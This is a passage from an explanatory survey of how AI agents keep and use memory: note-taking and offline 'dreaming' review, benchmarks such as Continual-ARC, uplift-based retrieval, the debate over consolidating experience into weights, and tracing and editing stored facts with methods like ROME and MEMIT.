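All three models gained a lot from keeping notes. The two newest gained less than Opus 5 only because they did better without notes, and all three reached about the same level with them. These scores compare notes with no memory, not with the full history, which did best in CL-Bench.

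The notes show the difference between generations more clearly. According to a Chinese account, 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 left scattered files of untested guesses about why its answers had been wrong. Opus 4.7 gathered its notes into one reference document and marked which facts it had checked. Opus 5 was the first to write notes in which most entries contained a rule, how it had verified the rule, the answers to earlier questions and warnings about traps.

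Sonnet 4.6 also answered without opening its notes more than half the time, while Sonnet 5 opened its notes first nine times in ten. Adding an instruction to read the notes first and test each guess nearly doubled Sonnet 4.6's score. Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, reports what appears to be the same result, a rise from 0.364 to 0.641. So the older models failed to learn partly because they didn't follow a simple routine.

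More specific rules about what to record can make memory less useful to stronger models. When Anthropic told Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 to record only their failures, both lost most of the benefit of memory. Anthropic now tells its best models to save what seems worth saving and leaves the details to them.

In another experiment, Anthropic had Claude models play *Pokémon Red*, a long video game in which badges mark the player's progress. 机器之心 reports that after about 10,000 steps, the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files in 225 folders and won one badge. It had created a file for every battle, item and character it met, and most of these files soon went out of date. At one point it started a fourth "main" memory folder and spent the next 17 steps creating six files and deleting nine, without making a move in the game.

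Claude Fable 5 had ten note files and four badges. It saved plans, routes and rules it had worked out, but not its money or position, because the screen shows those every turn. After failing seven times to catch a Magikarp, normally one of the easiest creatures to catch, the model changed the timing of its button presses and succeeded. It then wrote a rule to change the timing after three failed throws.

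The comparison gives good reason not to save everything, but it doesn't show how many of the three extra badges came from better notes. Fable 5 is a much stronger model and might have earned more badges even without notes. Giving each model the other's notes would have helped separate the effect of the notes from that of the model. The Magikarp rule is also weaker than it looks because it rests on a single success. Catching a creature depends partly on chance, so the timing may not have mattered.

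### Reviewing notes between sessions

An agent writing a note in the middle of a task often can't tell whether the note is right. Offline review, which Anthropic and others call "dreaming", lets the model check its notes between sessions. The model reads them alongside the raw logs, corrects mistakes, merges duplicates and reorganises the rest. According to the blogger kenhuangus, one dream in Anthropic's product for developers takes an existing store of notes and up to 100 past sessions, then writes a new store and leaves the original unchanged.

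In *Pokémon Red*, for example, the player has to cross a mountain by walking through caves from west to east, and a one-way ledge near the entrance leads back to the start. Claude wrote down that a certain building was on the east side of the mountain, when it was on the west. After leaving the building, Claude therefore noted that the mountain was behind it, walked the wrong way and fell off the ledge. In the run that kept this note, it fell three times and never reached the next city. Anthropic then ran a dream on the same notes. The mistake was obvious when the dream compared the note with the log, and with the corrected note Claude crossed the mountain and reached the city. This was one error in one game, but it shows that the raw log is worth keeping even if agents rarely benefit from searching it, because a dream needs it to check the notes.

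Dreaming can also build things that no single session would produce. Anthropic had agents based on Opus 5 write a wiki about the internal documents of a software company it had bought, some 350,000 files with 420 million tokens. Over 128 sessions, the agents explored the files, wrote linked pages, merged duplicates and checked statements against the originals. Anthropic then tested the wiki on 25 questions. Answers based on the wiki alone met 13% of the grading criteria after two sessions and 48% after 128. Answers based on search alone met 53%, and those based on both met 61% with about 20,000 fewer tokens per question. The eight-point lead over search alone is modest for a test of 25 questions, and the wiki reduces total token use only after the savings exceed the tokens spent on the 128 sessions.

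The advantage was larger when an answer depended on several documents. On 24 questions about company mergers, more than half of which needed information from more than one file, agents using a wiki met 87% of the criteria and agents using search met 73%. On another legal task, where each answer was usually in a single document, the wiki had no clear benefit. A wiki page can gather in advance pieces of information that are hard to find in one search, much as EntiGraph's generated text does for training.

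A wiki can also fail to condense anything. For one set of ten documents totalling 115 kilobytes, Claude wrote 68 pages totalling 203 kilobytes.

It is also not always obvious what the agents need to preserve. In a simulated acquisition, several agents filled in one shared table of contract terms and overwrote each other's entries. A report based on their wiki covered only 41 of 57 required facts. Anthropic had Claude study the failures and rewrite the instructions for building the wiki. In the new version, each contract had its own page, written by one agent, with the terms quoted word for word. Lorica reports that this version captured all 57 facts. Claude revised the instructions after studying failures on this same task, so they might work less well for another acquisition.

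*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which a model kept rewriting its memory over a long series of generated puzzles. The memory helped at first and then got worse. Checking each revision against the logs might prevent that, but one corrected note about a mountain is weak evidence that it would.

### The rule that did not arrive

An agent with good notes may do better on tasks it has already seen, on new ones, or on both. CL-Bench doesn't measure these gains separately. AgentCL and PATH-Bench, two other benchmarks from 2026, either repeat a sequence of tasks or reintroduce an earlier task later. This can show whether an agent reuses what it saved or whether newer memories interfere. But as Lenton and colleagues point out, the tasks come back unchanged, so an agent that stored the answer looks the same as one that learned the method.

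Continual-ARC avoids this by changing the details each time. It uses puzzles from ARC, a test in which the solver must infer from examples the hidden rule that turns one coloured grid into another. The agent sees each of 25 puzzles eight times, at irregular intervals. The puzzle's rule stays the same but the grid is new each time, so the agent can't reuse a saved answer. On each visit, it can request up to eight examples and submit up to eight wrong answers, with a penalty of 1 for each. The penalty for failing altogether is 16.

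After these 200 visits, the researchers froze everything the agent had learned and gave it two tests of 100 grids each. One used the same 25 puzzles and the other used 100 new ones. They compared the cost with that of an identical system whose memory they wiped before every visit:

share saved = (cost with wiped memory − cost with memory) / cost with wiped memory

The researchers mainly tested a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, and a stronger one, GLM-5.3 Flash, running in the agent software prime-agent. They also built two simple systems for comparison. One replays any examples the agent has already obtained. The other prompts the model to write a program that solves the puzzle, saves the program if it reproduces the examples, and runs it automatically when the puzzle appears again.

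| What carried over | Qwen, same puzzles | Qwen, new puzzles | GLM, same puzzles | GLM, new puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own notes | −1% | −1% | 25% | 0% |
| Notes, with instructions to save tested programs | 3% | about 0% | 74% | 7% |
| Saved examples | 37% | −1% | 44% | −2% |
| Saved programs | 65% | 3% | 81% | 5% |
| Trained weights | 57% | 29% | not tested | not tested |

On their own, both models did worse than a system that only keeps old examples. GLM had written down a rule for every puzzle, so its notes were not the problem. But prime-agent showed GLM only six stored entries per visit and chose them before the next puzzle was identified. GLM saw the right rule on only 40 of the 154 return visits for which one was available.

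With another model, GPT-6 Luna, none of three agent programs saved the examples it had obtained, and each failed in a different way. In prime-agent, an entry lasted beyond the session only if the agent marked it as global, which it never did. Hermes-agent loaded its skill files every time, but they contained general advice that made no difference. Openclaw never moved anything into its long-term memory.

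The results improved sharply once the researchers told the agents to write a program for each puzzle, test it on the examples, store it and reuse it. GLM then saved 74% on familiar puzzles, and GPT-6 Luna saved 62% to 72%, depending on the software. The tools had already been good enough, but the agents didn't use them this way on their own, and their standard instructions didn't tell them to. The smaller Qwen benefited only when GLM wrote the notes and both models had the new instructions, and it then saved 34%.

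These results may be somewhat unfair to prime-agent, because some of its built-in skills, including one for refining its memory, failed to load during the tests. Lenton's employer builds agent systems, though it made none of those in the comparison.

No form of notes produced a measurable saving on new puzzles, though GLM's 7% could be due to chance. The new puzzles draw on the same library of 160 operations as the puzzles in the same-puzzle test, so notes about those operations could have helped. But the agents' notes and programs dealt with particular puzzles.

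Lenton and colleagues also tried training the weights. Qwen played the puzzles, and GLM, which had the extra instructions, provided the reply it would have given in each situation Qwen reached. Between rounds, a LoRA update trained Qwen to imitate those replies. After the training, Qwen solved 47 to 52 of the 100 new puzzles with nothing about them in its notes, up from 18 before.

Part of that gain came from learning to operate the software. The untrained model solved 31 new puzzles in a plain loop without the agent software, and 22 to 33 in the software with the extra instructions. The trained model beat all of these results, so it had probably also become better at the puzzles. Training on the experience of two users with different puzzles raised the saving on new ones from 29% to 40%, and Lorica reports a 62% success rate in that case. Adding two more users brought no further improvement.

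The result depended on a stronger model that showed Qwen what to do. The researchers also tried to train Qwen without such a teacher, by reinforcement learning and by self-distillation, but neither worked. A frontier model has no obvious teacher of this kind. It might also write more general notes than a model with 9 billion weights does.

### Fetching the memories that help

Every puzzle in Continual-ARC has an identifying label, so software can easily find the right note if it waits until the puzzle is known. Support requests have no such label, so most memory systems search by similarity, which can be as unreliable for finding memories as it is for finding documents.

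*UPLIFTMEM* (Liang, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to buy a waterproof backpack for under $60. Without memory, the agent picks one for $49. With the memory most similar to the task, a recommendation from an earlier purchase, it buys one for $89. A less similar memory, a tip about filtering by price, would have kept it within budget.

Their alternative is to score memories by their effect on the result. For a task and a set of memories S, let V be the expected outcome, which counts both success and, once the agent does well enough, a lower cost. The uplift is

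uplift(task, S) = V(task, S) − V(task, no memories)

The uplift is the same subtraction as CL-Bench's gain, applied to a single decision about what to fetch. If it is negative, the agent does better with no memories, and the system can choose to fetch none.

Scoring whole sets matters because a memory's usefulness can depend on the others in the set. Two notes that both state the cents rule help no more than one. Task C needs both the cents rule and the time-zone rule, so a note on either may not help alone, even though the two together help a great deal. UpliftMem builds a set one memory at a time, using a trained model to predict the uplift. It keeps two candidate sets while building, so a memory that looks useless at first can stay in a set until the memory it needs is added.

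To learn these values, the system has to run the same task with and without a given set, which takes a lot of compute. Wrong ratings also tend to persist, because a set that the model wrongly rates as poor rarely gets picked, which leaves little evidence to correct the rating. UpliftMem therefore uses part of its training to try sets that it would not otherwise have chosen.

It picks the trials most likely to change a decision. Suppose the model predicts that one set is better than another by μ, and a trial could shift that prediction by a typical amount s. Under the assumption that the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, the expected benefit of the trial is

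benefit = s · ψ(|μ|/s), where ψ(t) = φ(t) − t · Φ(−t)

Here φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative probability. With s = 0.1, a trial between two sets that look equally good (μ = 0) has a benefit of about 0.04. If one set is already ahead by 0.2, the benefit drops to about 0.0008, because the trial would almost never reverse the choice.

Liang and colleagues kept the stored memories and the agent's model fixed and changed only which memories the agent received. On MemSyco-Bench, which tests whether an agent uses its memories when it should, the share of correct decisions rose from 41.7% to 66.5% with a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights, and from 44.4% to 68.8% with one with 8 billion. Scoring whole sets of memories beat scoring each memory separately by about 9 points. Choosing trials by their expected benefit beat choosing them at random by 10.6 and 13.9 points.

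The method needs tasks that can be scored and run repeatedly, so it suits online shopping and code with tests better than most office work. It also still uses an ordinary similarity search to select candidate notes, which may leave out a helpful note that looks unrelated to the task.

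## Whether experience must reach the weights

An agent with good notes can improve a lot at familiar work without any change to its weights. Some researchers expect notes and better models to cover almost everything people mean by learning on the job. Others think an agent also needs consolidation, which means moving what it has learned from its notes or logs into its weights.

### The case against relying on notes

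Xu, Dai and Zhang give the most explicit argument for consolidation. They compare an agent's notes to a diary. People who write down a lesson have to look it up to benefit from it, but once they absorb it, they can use it anywhere. The paper also cites a classic study in which beginning physics students grouped problems by surface features, such as inclined planes, while experts grouped them by principles, such as conservation of energy. It argues that an agent with fixed weights remains a beginner however many notes it collects.

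Human learning may be a poor guide to language models, so the argument rests mainly on a theorem about how many examples each kind of system needs. It has three premises about a system that relies on retrieval:

1. Each task combines two concepts out of k. There are N = k(k − 1)/2 such pairs, and all are equally likely to come up.
2. The store holds correct answers for n of the pairs. When one of those pairs comes up, the system finds the answer and gets the task right.
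3. When any other pair comes up, the model can study examples from the store and reason about them, but it is right at most a fraction a of the time.

The system's accuracy over all pairs is then at most

n/N + (1 − n/N) · a

and reaching a target accuracy t requires

n ≥ (t − a)/(1 − a) · N

Suppose Lark has 100 features, such as refunds, discounts and daily reports, and each task combines two of them, giving 4,950 possible pairs. If the model gets 60% of unfamiliar combinations right and the target is 90%, the store needs at least (0.3/0.4) × 4,950 = 3,712.5 examples, which rounds up to 3,713. With 200 features it would need 14,925, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of features. If the model gets 80% of unfamiliar combinations right, the minimum for 100 features falls to 2,475. At 90% it is zero, because the model already meets the target.

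For a system that trains on the examples, the theorem uses a standard result from learning theory. The number of examples it needs is at most proportional to

(d · log(1/(1 − t)) + log(1/β)) / (1 − t)

d measures how complex the family of possible rules is, and β is the accepted chance that training fails. The number of concepts doesn't appear, so a simple rule takes no more examples to learn in a field with 200 concepts than in one with 100. The result doesn't specify the constant of proportionality. If it were 1, a learner with d = 1, t = 0.9 and β = 0.05 would need about 53 examples. With d = 100 it would need about 2,300, which is not far below 3,713. Training therefore has a large advantage only when the rule behind the combinations is simple.

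### What the theorem assumes about training

The theorem assumes an ideal trained learner that considers a family of rules including the correct one and reliably finds a rule that fits.

Xu, Dai and Zhang illustrate this with an arithmetic puzzle. Each concept is a number, and the answer for a pair is the remainder when their product plus a secret constant is divided by a prime. If the prime is 101, the example "7 and 9 give 80" shows that the constant is 17, since 7 × 9 = 63. A learner that already knows the form of the rule therefore needs only this one example to work out every other answer. For 12 and 20, the sum is 240 + 17 = 257, which leaves a remainder of 55.

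But finding the form is most of the difficulty, and the theorem assumes the trained learner already has it. A fixed model given the form could also work out the constant from one stored example. The paper assumes that fixed models are bad at this arithmetic when the prime is large, but an agent that can run code could do it easily.

Real fine-tuning is also far from the ideal, as the reversal curse and the trained models' low scores on two-hop questions showed. So the theorem shows that a good enough learner would need few examples, but not that fine-tuning a language model produces one. The paper says that its result is conditional on an "appropriate" learner.

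Assuming that search always finds a stored answer overstates how well retrieval works, because search often fails in practice. But assuming that all pairs are equally common understates it, because most work is repetitive. If a tenth of the 4,950 pairs made up 80% of Lark tasks, storing only those 495 would give an accuracy of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 92%, which beats the target.

### Objections and replies

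Most objections concern the third premise, the limit on what a fixed model can do with an unfamiliar combination.

One objection is that models can infer rules from examples in their context. Prompting methods that break a problem into simpler parts or show the model how to combine basic skills can greatly improve results on new combinations. Xu, Dai and Zhang accept this, but reply that such methods raise *a*, and that the theorem does not apply once *a* reaches the target.

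A store can also hold rules instead of examples. One sentence saying that Lark 4 expresses amounts in cents applies to every feature that handles money, so nobody has to store each combination. The reply concedes that a written rule or program can generalise perfectly from the context, but points out that the agent still has to retrieve it. This concession turns much of the dispute into a practical question about whether agents write good rules and find them again. In the Continual-ARC puzzles, GLM-5.3 Flash had more trouble finding rules than writing good ones.

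Longer context windows weaken the premise too. If each example takes 30 tokens, all 4,950 pairs fit into about 150,000 tokens, a fraction of what current models accept. Xu, Dai and Zhang reply with an estimate that models with 128,000-token windows effectively use only about 20,000 tokens. Given the long-context results described earlier, that figure is probably out of date for recalling facts, though it may still hold for harder tasks such as tracking changes.

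Some systems leave the language model unchanged and train the component that chooses what to retrieve. Those who hold that experience must reach the weights reply that a search policy trained on experience is also lasting learning, and so should be classed with weight updates. This is reasonable, but it makes their position harder to refute, because a success for trained search then counts in favour of training.

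The remaining point, about persistence, is true by definition. If the weights never change, an agent without its notes performs exactly as it did on its first day. Whether this matters depends on how often an agent has to work without the right notes. The theorem can't settle that, but it does identify something to measure, namely how often a fixed model handles new combinations correctly in a given field. Xu, Dai and Zhang acknowledge that they have not tested their claim by comparing the two approaches on a frontier model with equal computing budgets.

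### What training leaves out

Stored records also keep details that seemed useless at the time, an advantage the theorem doesn't account for. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) starts from old experiments in which rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze and ignored its food and water. When the rats were hungry later, they rushed to where the food was. They had learned something irrelevant to what they were doing at the time, which psychologists call latent learning.

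The researchers tested whether language models do the same. They trained models from scratch on many codebooks, each of which replaced 40 symbols with others. Some documents gave a codebook's definition, some showed a message encoded with it, and some did both. In some codebooks, a few symbols appeared in the definition but never in an encoded message. After training, the models could encode these symbols when the definition was in their context. Without it, they almost always failed, even though they could recite the definition.

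Retrieval fixed this. The researchers gave another model several earlier documents with each task, including at least one relevant document, during both training and testing. This model encoded the unused symbols very well. Retrieval also solved a version of the reversal problem. It helped agents in simulated mazes find objects they had often passed but never had as a goal, though they still did much worse with these than with familiar goals.

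Lampinen and colleagues argue that training on an experience mainly stores what the task at the time required. A developer can write out other implications and train on them too, as EntiGraph does, but has to guess which will matter. Storing a record avoids the guess. Suppose the log of the $1,250 lunch also records that the shop closes its books at 4 a.m. A training example about cents would probably omit this. If someone asks a month later why the shop's daily totals look wrong, the explanation is still in the log.

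This is good evidence for keeping raw records, but weaker evidence that retrieval works in practice, because the researchers chose the relevant documents themselves. In the lunch example, a search would have to connect a question about daily totals with a log about an overcharged customer.

The models also had to learn how to use what they retrieved. In the reversal test, an eighth of the training documents stated a relation in both directions, which let the model practise reversing it within one text. A model trained without those documents got only about 12% of the held-out reversals right, even with retrieval. Large pretrained models have had far more practice of this kind, but the result suggests that training can improve how well a model uses retrieved text.

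### Tests that compare the two

Xu, Dai and Zhang cite *ParamMem* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) as the most direct evidence for putting experience into the weights. The paper builds on a common method in which an agent attempts a problem, receives feedback such as test results, writes a comment on what went wrong and tries again. The agent's comments tend to be repetitive. One remedy is to store solutions to earlier problems and retrieve those most similar to the current one. ParamMem instead trains a separate model with LoRA on thousands of problems, each paired with a list of likely mistakes or, for multi-hop questions, a breakdown into smaller questions. Given a new problem, the trained model writes a comment for the agent to read.

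In the table, Llama 3.1 8B is the agent and makes up to five attempts per problem. The fourth column gives its results with stored solutions, and the fifth gives its results with comments from the trained model. "Both" means the agent gets the stored solutions and the comments.

| Test | Who wrote the training text | One attempt | Stored solutions | Trained model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
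| HumanEval (code) | a stronger model | 59.2% | 79.6% | 82.9% | not reported |
| HumanEval (code) | Llama itself | 59.2% | 79.6% | 78.1% | 86.6% |
| HotpotQA (multi-hop) | a stronger model | 57.7% | 72.0% | 78.3% | not reported |
| HotpotQA (multi-hop) | Llama itself | 57.7% | 72.0% | 76.3% | 83.3% |
| MATH (competition problems) | a stronger model | 48.2% | 73.0% | 68.0% | 75.5% |

The trained model did better than stored solutions on HotpotQA but worse on MATH, where a similar worked problem is especially useful. On code, the trained model's lead disappeared when it learned from Llama's own text, so the lead may have come from the stronger model's knowledge. However, a stronger agent, Qwen3-Next-80B, did better on HotpotQA with stored solutions (83.3%) than with either of two trained models (79.7% and 76.3%).

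ParamMem also doesn't really test whether an agent's experience belongs in its weights. The trained model learned from a prepared set of problems, not from the agent's work. Its comments reach the agent as text in the context, and the agent's weights stay fixed. The clearest result is that the two methods work well together. Yao and colleagues think this is because both make the comments more varied, which gives the agent more ideas about what went wrong. Across five datasets, more varied comments went with higher scores.

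*Externalise the Memory* (Tu, 2026) comes closer to a direct comparison. The task was to move a simulated robot arm to within 5 centimetres of a cube. In each round, the model Gemma 4 31B used an image to choose a target point, and ordinary control software moved the arm there. After each attempt, the model wrote a lesson. At the start of the next attempt, it received the lessons and first camera images from the most similar earlier attempts.

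Tu then trained four LoRA add-ons on attempts by this note-taking agent. All four learned from the same 2,791 rounds. Each learned to produce the agent's action, and some also learned to produce its reasoning, the retrieved lesson or both. The table shows successes out of 100 attempts, with and without the stored lessons.

| Model | Without stored lessons | With stored lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 22 | 48 |
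| Trained on actions | 25 | 53 |
| Trained on actions and reasoning | 15 | 49 |
| Trained on actions and lessons | 19 | 55 |
| Trained on all three | 26 | 53 |

(The 22 comes from a separate set of attempts with different starting positions.)

The most cited figure is the rise from 15 to 49, a gain of 34 points with the same weights. Tu had not registered that comparison in advance, but had registered one between the model trained on all three kinds of text, without stored lessons, and the model that scored 49. Those two differed by 23 points. The 34-point gain also starts from the lowest score in the column, but the other trained models gained 27 to 36 points, so the effect of retrieval doesn't depend on which one Tu used.

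Putting the lessons into the weights seemed to make no difference. The model trained on all three kinds of text had one more success than the model trained only on actions. But the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from −11 to +13 points, and Tu calculates that a test of this size had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting the 10-point gain Tu was looking for. Tu therefore withdrew the claim that training on the lessons helps, but did not claim to have refuted it.

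On the arm's first move, the model without memory aimed an average of about 10.6 centimetres to one side of the starting position, which was usually too far. All the trained models reduced this to 7 or 8 centimetres and applied much the same correction each time. With stored lessons, the distance averaged about 3 centimetres and varied much more between attempts. In follow-up tests, these moves tracked the correction each situation needed. Tu concludes that training taught the average correction, while retrieval supplied the one each case needed.

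The training was fairly weak, however. It consisted of one pass of supervised fine-tuning and one of preference training, without the varied rewriting that helped models learn facts in earlier experiments. Retrieval also supplied images that the training text lacked. On a harder task with two arms, stored lessons raised successes only from 14 to 20 out of 100, which could be due to chance. The result is strong evidence that retrieval helped on one simple task, but not that storing experience in weights works poorly in general.

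The Continual-ARC puzzles gave the opposite result on new problems, where training saved 29% of the cost and notes saved almost nothing. The results may differ because the best place to store experience depends on what the agent has to learn. In Tu's task, the right move depends on where the cube is, and a similar past attempt is a good guide. A new puzzle has a new rule, so notes on old puzzles help little, but practice at working out such rules can carry over.

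Tu cites a study by Wu and colleagues that supports this explanation. They gave agents that operate graphical interfaces the same pieces of experience either in the context or through the weights. Facts about the current state and step-by-step procedures worked better in the context, while general lessons and ways of locating items on the screen worked better in the weights. How often a piece of experience was relevant and how much it depended on the situation determined which route worked better.

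### Combining notes and training

If notes and training suit different things, an agent could use both. In *Position*, Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026) propose a design with two modes. While working, the agent saves experiences and retrieves them when they are relevant, which lets it adapt at once. Between periods of work, it reviews the stored experiences and trains its main model on the useful parts. This training is meant to improve general skills and reduce the need for retrieval, not to memorise every event. It happens only occasionally, to limit the forgetting that frequent updates cause.

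This plan has not been tested, and the difficult part is deciding what to train on. Xu, Dai and Zhang, who favour a similar design, point out that consolidating too early can teach the model accidents and noise, while waiting too long lets outdated records accumulate. Solving question B once gives an agent no way to predict whether the cents rule will apply to a hundred more customers or whether Lark 5 will change it next week. Xu, Dai and Zhang would keep temporary and user-specific information in the external store. For the rest, they would rely on retrieval until a proposed weight update passes a set of checks, including one for whether the model has lost abilities.

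Existing methods combine the two in different ways. One is to train something that the model reads like context, as *Cartridges* (2025) does for a document. Normally, a model processes a document and stores a set of internal vectors for each token, which it uses while answering. A cartridge is a much smaller set of such vectors, trained to serve the same purpose. The model's own weights don't change, and an operator can load a cartridge only when it's relevant.

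The training material comes from self-study, the paper's term for a model questioning itself about the document. Some prompts call for a factual detail, such as a name or date. Others call for a question that combines a fact from the document with one from elsewhere. If a document names a company's chief executive, the question might be who that person is married to. For the Lark manual, it could be which of the supported currencies have no smaller unit. The manual lists the currencies, and the model already knows that Japan no longer uses a coin smaller than the yen. Questions like these give the model practice in using the document together with its other knowledge, which training on the text alone rarely provides.

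Another approach is to teach a model to search its own weights. RING (Xu, Pang and colleagues) first trains an added part of the model on about 170,000 news articles. It then trains the model to write out the most relevant passage from memory and answer from it. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards correct answers and passages that match the original article. This last stage raised an 8-billion-weight model's accuracy on English questions from 28.4% to 35.1%, which suggests that the model had stored many facts it could not yet recall.

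| Method | 8B, English | 8B, Chinese | 14B, English | 14B, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.8% | 7.2% | 7.3% | 7.7% |
| Full fine-tuning | 26.9% | 27.1% | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| RING | 35.1% | 32.4% | 41.2% | 37.9% |
| Best retrieval system | 39.5% | 41.1% | 38.3% | 39.8% |

RING beat ordinary fine-tuning throughout, but it beat the best retrieval system in only one of four comparisons. Even that win is slightly doubtful, because the retrieval system unexpectedly did worse with the larger model than with the smaller one. RING has a clearer advantage in speed, since the 8B version began its answer after 0.4 seconds, while the best retrieval system took about 4 seconds.

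RING has two drawbacks for an agent. It needs more training to take in new information, so it suits a stable collection better than a daily stream of experience. The passages it writes out also look like quotations, but they come from memory and may be wrong.

### Training an agent to use its notes

The most promising combination may be to keep facts in notes and train the model to use them. The company Engram, which shares its name with the lookup table described earlier, tested this in November 2026 for *Learning in a world of notes* (2026). An agent based on Claude models first wrote notes about a large collection of files. Engram then gave a smaller open model the notes, the files and a series of tasks, and trained it by reinforcement learning. The reward was higher for accurate answers and lower for costly ones. The notes stayed the same during training, and the final test used new tasks.

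The three collections were about 100 million tokens of emails, memos and spreadsheets from an invented law firm; the database of an invented office-supplies business, with inconsistent names and definitions; and Engram's own internal workspace. Training raised accuracy by 7 to 20 percentage points over the same model without training, given the same notes and a carefully tuned prompt. The trained models also did better than frontier models that used the same notes. Training cost 5% to 30% as much as building the notes, and Engram estimates that it pays for itself within days through savings over a frontier model of similar accuracy.

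The trained models may simply have memorised where things were in the notes. Engram tested for this by letting the notes change after training. A model trained once on the first version still beat the untrained model after edits totalling 23 million tokens, so a lot of what it had learned was general. In one illustration, an agent reads a note to find out which of two setup guides is current, then opens that guide for the details, a habit that remains useful when the guides change.

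This avoids a main weakness of storing facts in the weights, which is that the facts go out of date. It also fits Lampinen and colleagues' finding that models need practice to benefit from retrieved text. But the trained agent only read notes, and an agent learning from its own work also needs to write them. Because the training tasks came from the same collections as the test, some of the gain probably reflects familiarity with that kind of task.

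Other projects move experience itself into the weights. Tu lists several, including EDGE and UniMem. EDGE trains an agent with the help of retrieved experience so that the agent can later work without it. UniMem stores recurring patterns in the weights and rare events externally. In robotics, the company Physical Intelligence has trained a model further on experience to improve it.

### Two forecasts

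*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent can keep learning without continuous changes to the weights of its main model. The agent would store its experience, revise what it has stored, and use feedback on its results to improve how it manages the store. The paper also proposes a law for how performance grows with experience and storage, but its curves are illustrative, not measured.

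The practical case for this forecast is stronger than the theoretical one. Newer models already write better notes than older ones, and developers can train that skill by rewarding a model when its notes help a later session. General ability improves anyway, because developers release new models every few months, and each new model can use the old one's notes. A company that trained its own version of a model would have to repeat the training with every release. It would also lose some of the savings from serving many customers with the same weights.

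Space is not an immediate obstacle either. Suppose a support agent for Lark handles 30 requests a day and writes 100 tokens of notes on each. If half of a million-token window is free for notes, it would take 500,000 / 3,000 ≈ 167 days to fill, even if nobody shortened or deleted any. By then a better model would probably be available to condense them. Cost is a bigger problem, because at the prices given earlier, a prompt with 500,000 tokens of notes would cost about $10 each time before any discount for caching. In practice the agent would have to select which notes to read, and many of the systems described so far go wrong at that step.

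The other forecast is that agents will need to learn through their weights. Dorovatas and colleagues argue that a fixed model can't adapt to fundamental changes in its work or its users' needs, and that an external store either grows without limit or loses important information when the agent compresses it. Some knowledge is also hard to write down. An experienced programmer may sense that a design will cause trouble without being able to state a rule that a note could record. Context probably only lets a model recombine abilities it already has, while training can build new ones.

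The main obstacle to this second forecast is that the methods aren't ready. A day's work gives a model very little to train on, and updates still damage older abilities. The successful training in Continual-ARC also needed a stronger model as a teacher, and the most capable models have no stronger model to learn from. Better methods could remove these obstacles. Some techniques for reducing forgetting are promising, but nobody has yet shown that they work reliably on a frontier model that learns from its own deployment.

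The two forecasts also overlap. If developers train their next model on records of agents' work, experience still reaches the weights, but every few months instead of every night. That could work for general skills, such as debugging payment software. It's less suited to one company's private practices, which the company may not want in a model that its competitors also use. Those would have to stay in notes or go into a private add-on.

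Xu, Dai and Zhang propose an experiment that could help decide between them. An agent would work in one field for many sessions, meeting each concept only separately, and then face tasks that combine the concepts in new ways. The experiment would compare four versions of the same model: one that searches its past sessions, one that retrieves written summaries of the rules, one that trains on its experience, and one that does both. All four would have the same examples, computing budget and storage, and would take the test both with and without their notes. If a model with fixed weights consistently matched the trained one in some field, that would refute the claim that training performs better there. CL-Bench has not yet tested a system that trains, and Continual-ARC has trained only one small model, on puzzles.

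## Inspecting, correcting and deleting what was stored

Suppose Lark 5 goes back to dollars. A support agent that learned the cents rule now gives wrong advice to shops that upgrade, whether the rule is in its notes or in its weights. The operator has to find the source of the advice and correct it without changing the advice for shops that still run version 4. If a customer's bank details ended up in the same place, the operator has to delete those too.

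All of this is easier with an external store, though stores also fail in ways of their own.

| Operation | External store | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trace an answer | See which entries were in the context | No record links an answer to a training text |
| Correct | Rewrite the entry | Train further or edit, after which related answers may stay wrong |
| Delete | Remove the entry, its old versions and any copies | Retrain without the text, or train until the model stops producing it |
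| Limit who is affected | Give each user or team a separate store | Give each user or team a separate adapter |

### Tracing an answer

With retrieval, software can log which notes were in the context when the model answered. The log doesn't prove that a particular note caused a wrong answer, because the model may have relied on its weights. To check, the operator can remove the note and ask again. If the wrong answer becomes much less likely, the note was responsible. This takes one more run of the model, while the same check for a training document would mean training a second model without it.

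Knowing where the note came from also helps. *LEDGER* (2026) proposes a memory that records each fact's source, the period when it was true and whether a user has asked to delete it. An operator could then tell whether the cents rule came from a release note or a customer's guess.

### Editing one fact in the weights

Knowledge editing tries to correct a model's weights as directly as one corrects a note. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced ROME, the best-known method. It starts with causal tracing, in which researchers scramble the subject's name in a question so that the model can no longer answer, then restore its original internal states one at a time to see which ones bring the answer back. Edits work best at the last token of the name, in the middle layers.

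ROME treats one weight matrix W at that point as a lookup table. The key k is the model's internal state at the end of the name, and the product Wk is the value that leads later layers to the answer. ROME searches for a value v that would lead to the new answer, then adds a matrix Δ so that (W + Δ)k = v. The simplest such matrix is

Δ = (v − Wk)kᵀ / (k · k)

This also shows where side effects come from. For any other key k′, the output shifts by

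(v − Wk) · (k · k′) / (k · k)

Suppose an operator edits the unit for Lark 5, and the key for "Lark 4" has an overlap of 0.6 with the key for "Lark 5" (the last fraction above). Then 60% of the shift also applies to Lark 4, which should have stayed the same. ROME's full formula reduces this spillover by accounting for which keys are common, but it can't separate almost identical keys.

MEMIT extends the method to many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. It looks for a Δ that makes this sum small:

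Σ ‖(W + Δ)kᵢ − vᵢ‖² + λ Σ ‖Δkⱼ‖²

The first part covers the facts to change. The second covers a sample of other facts, and λ sets how strongly the method protects them.

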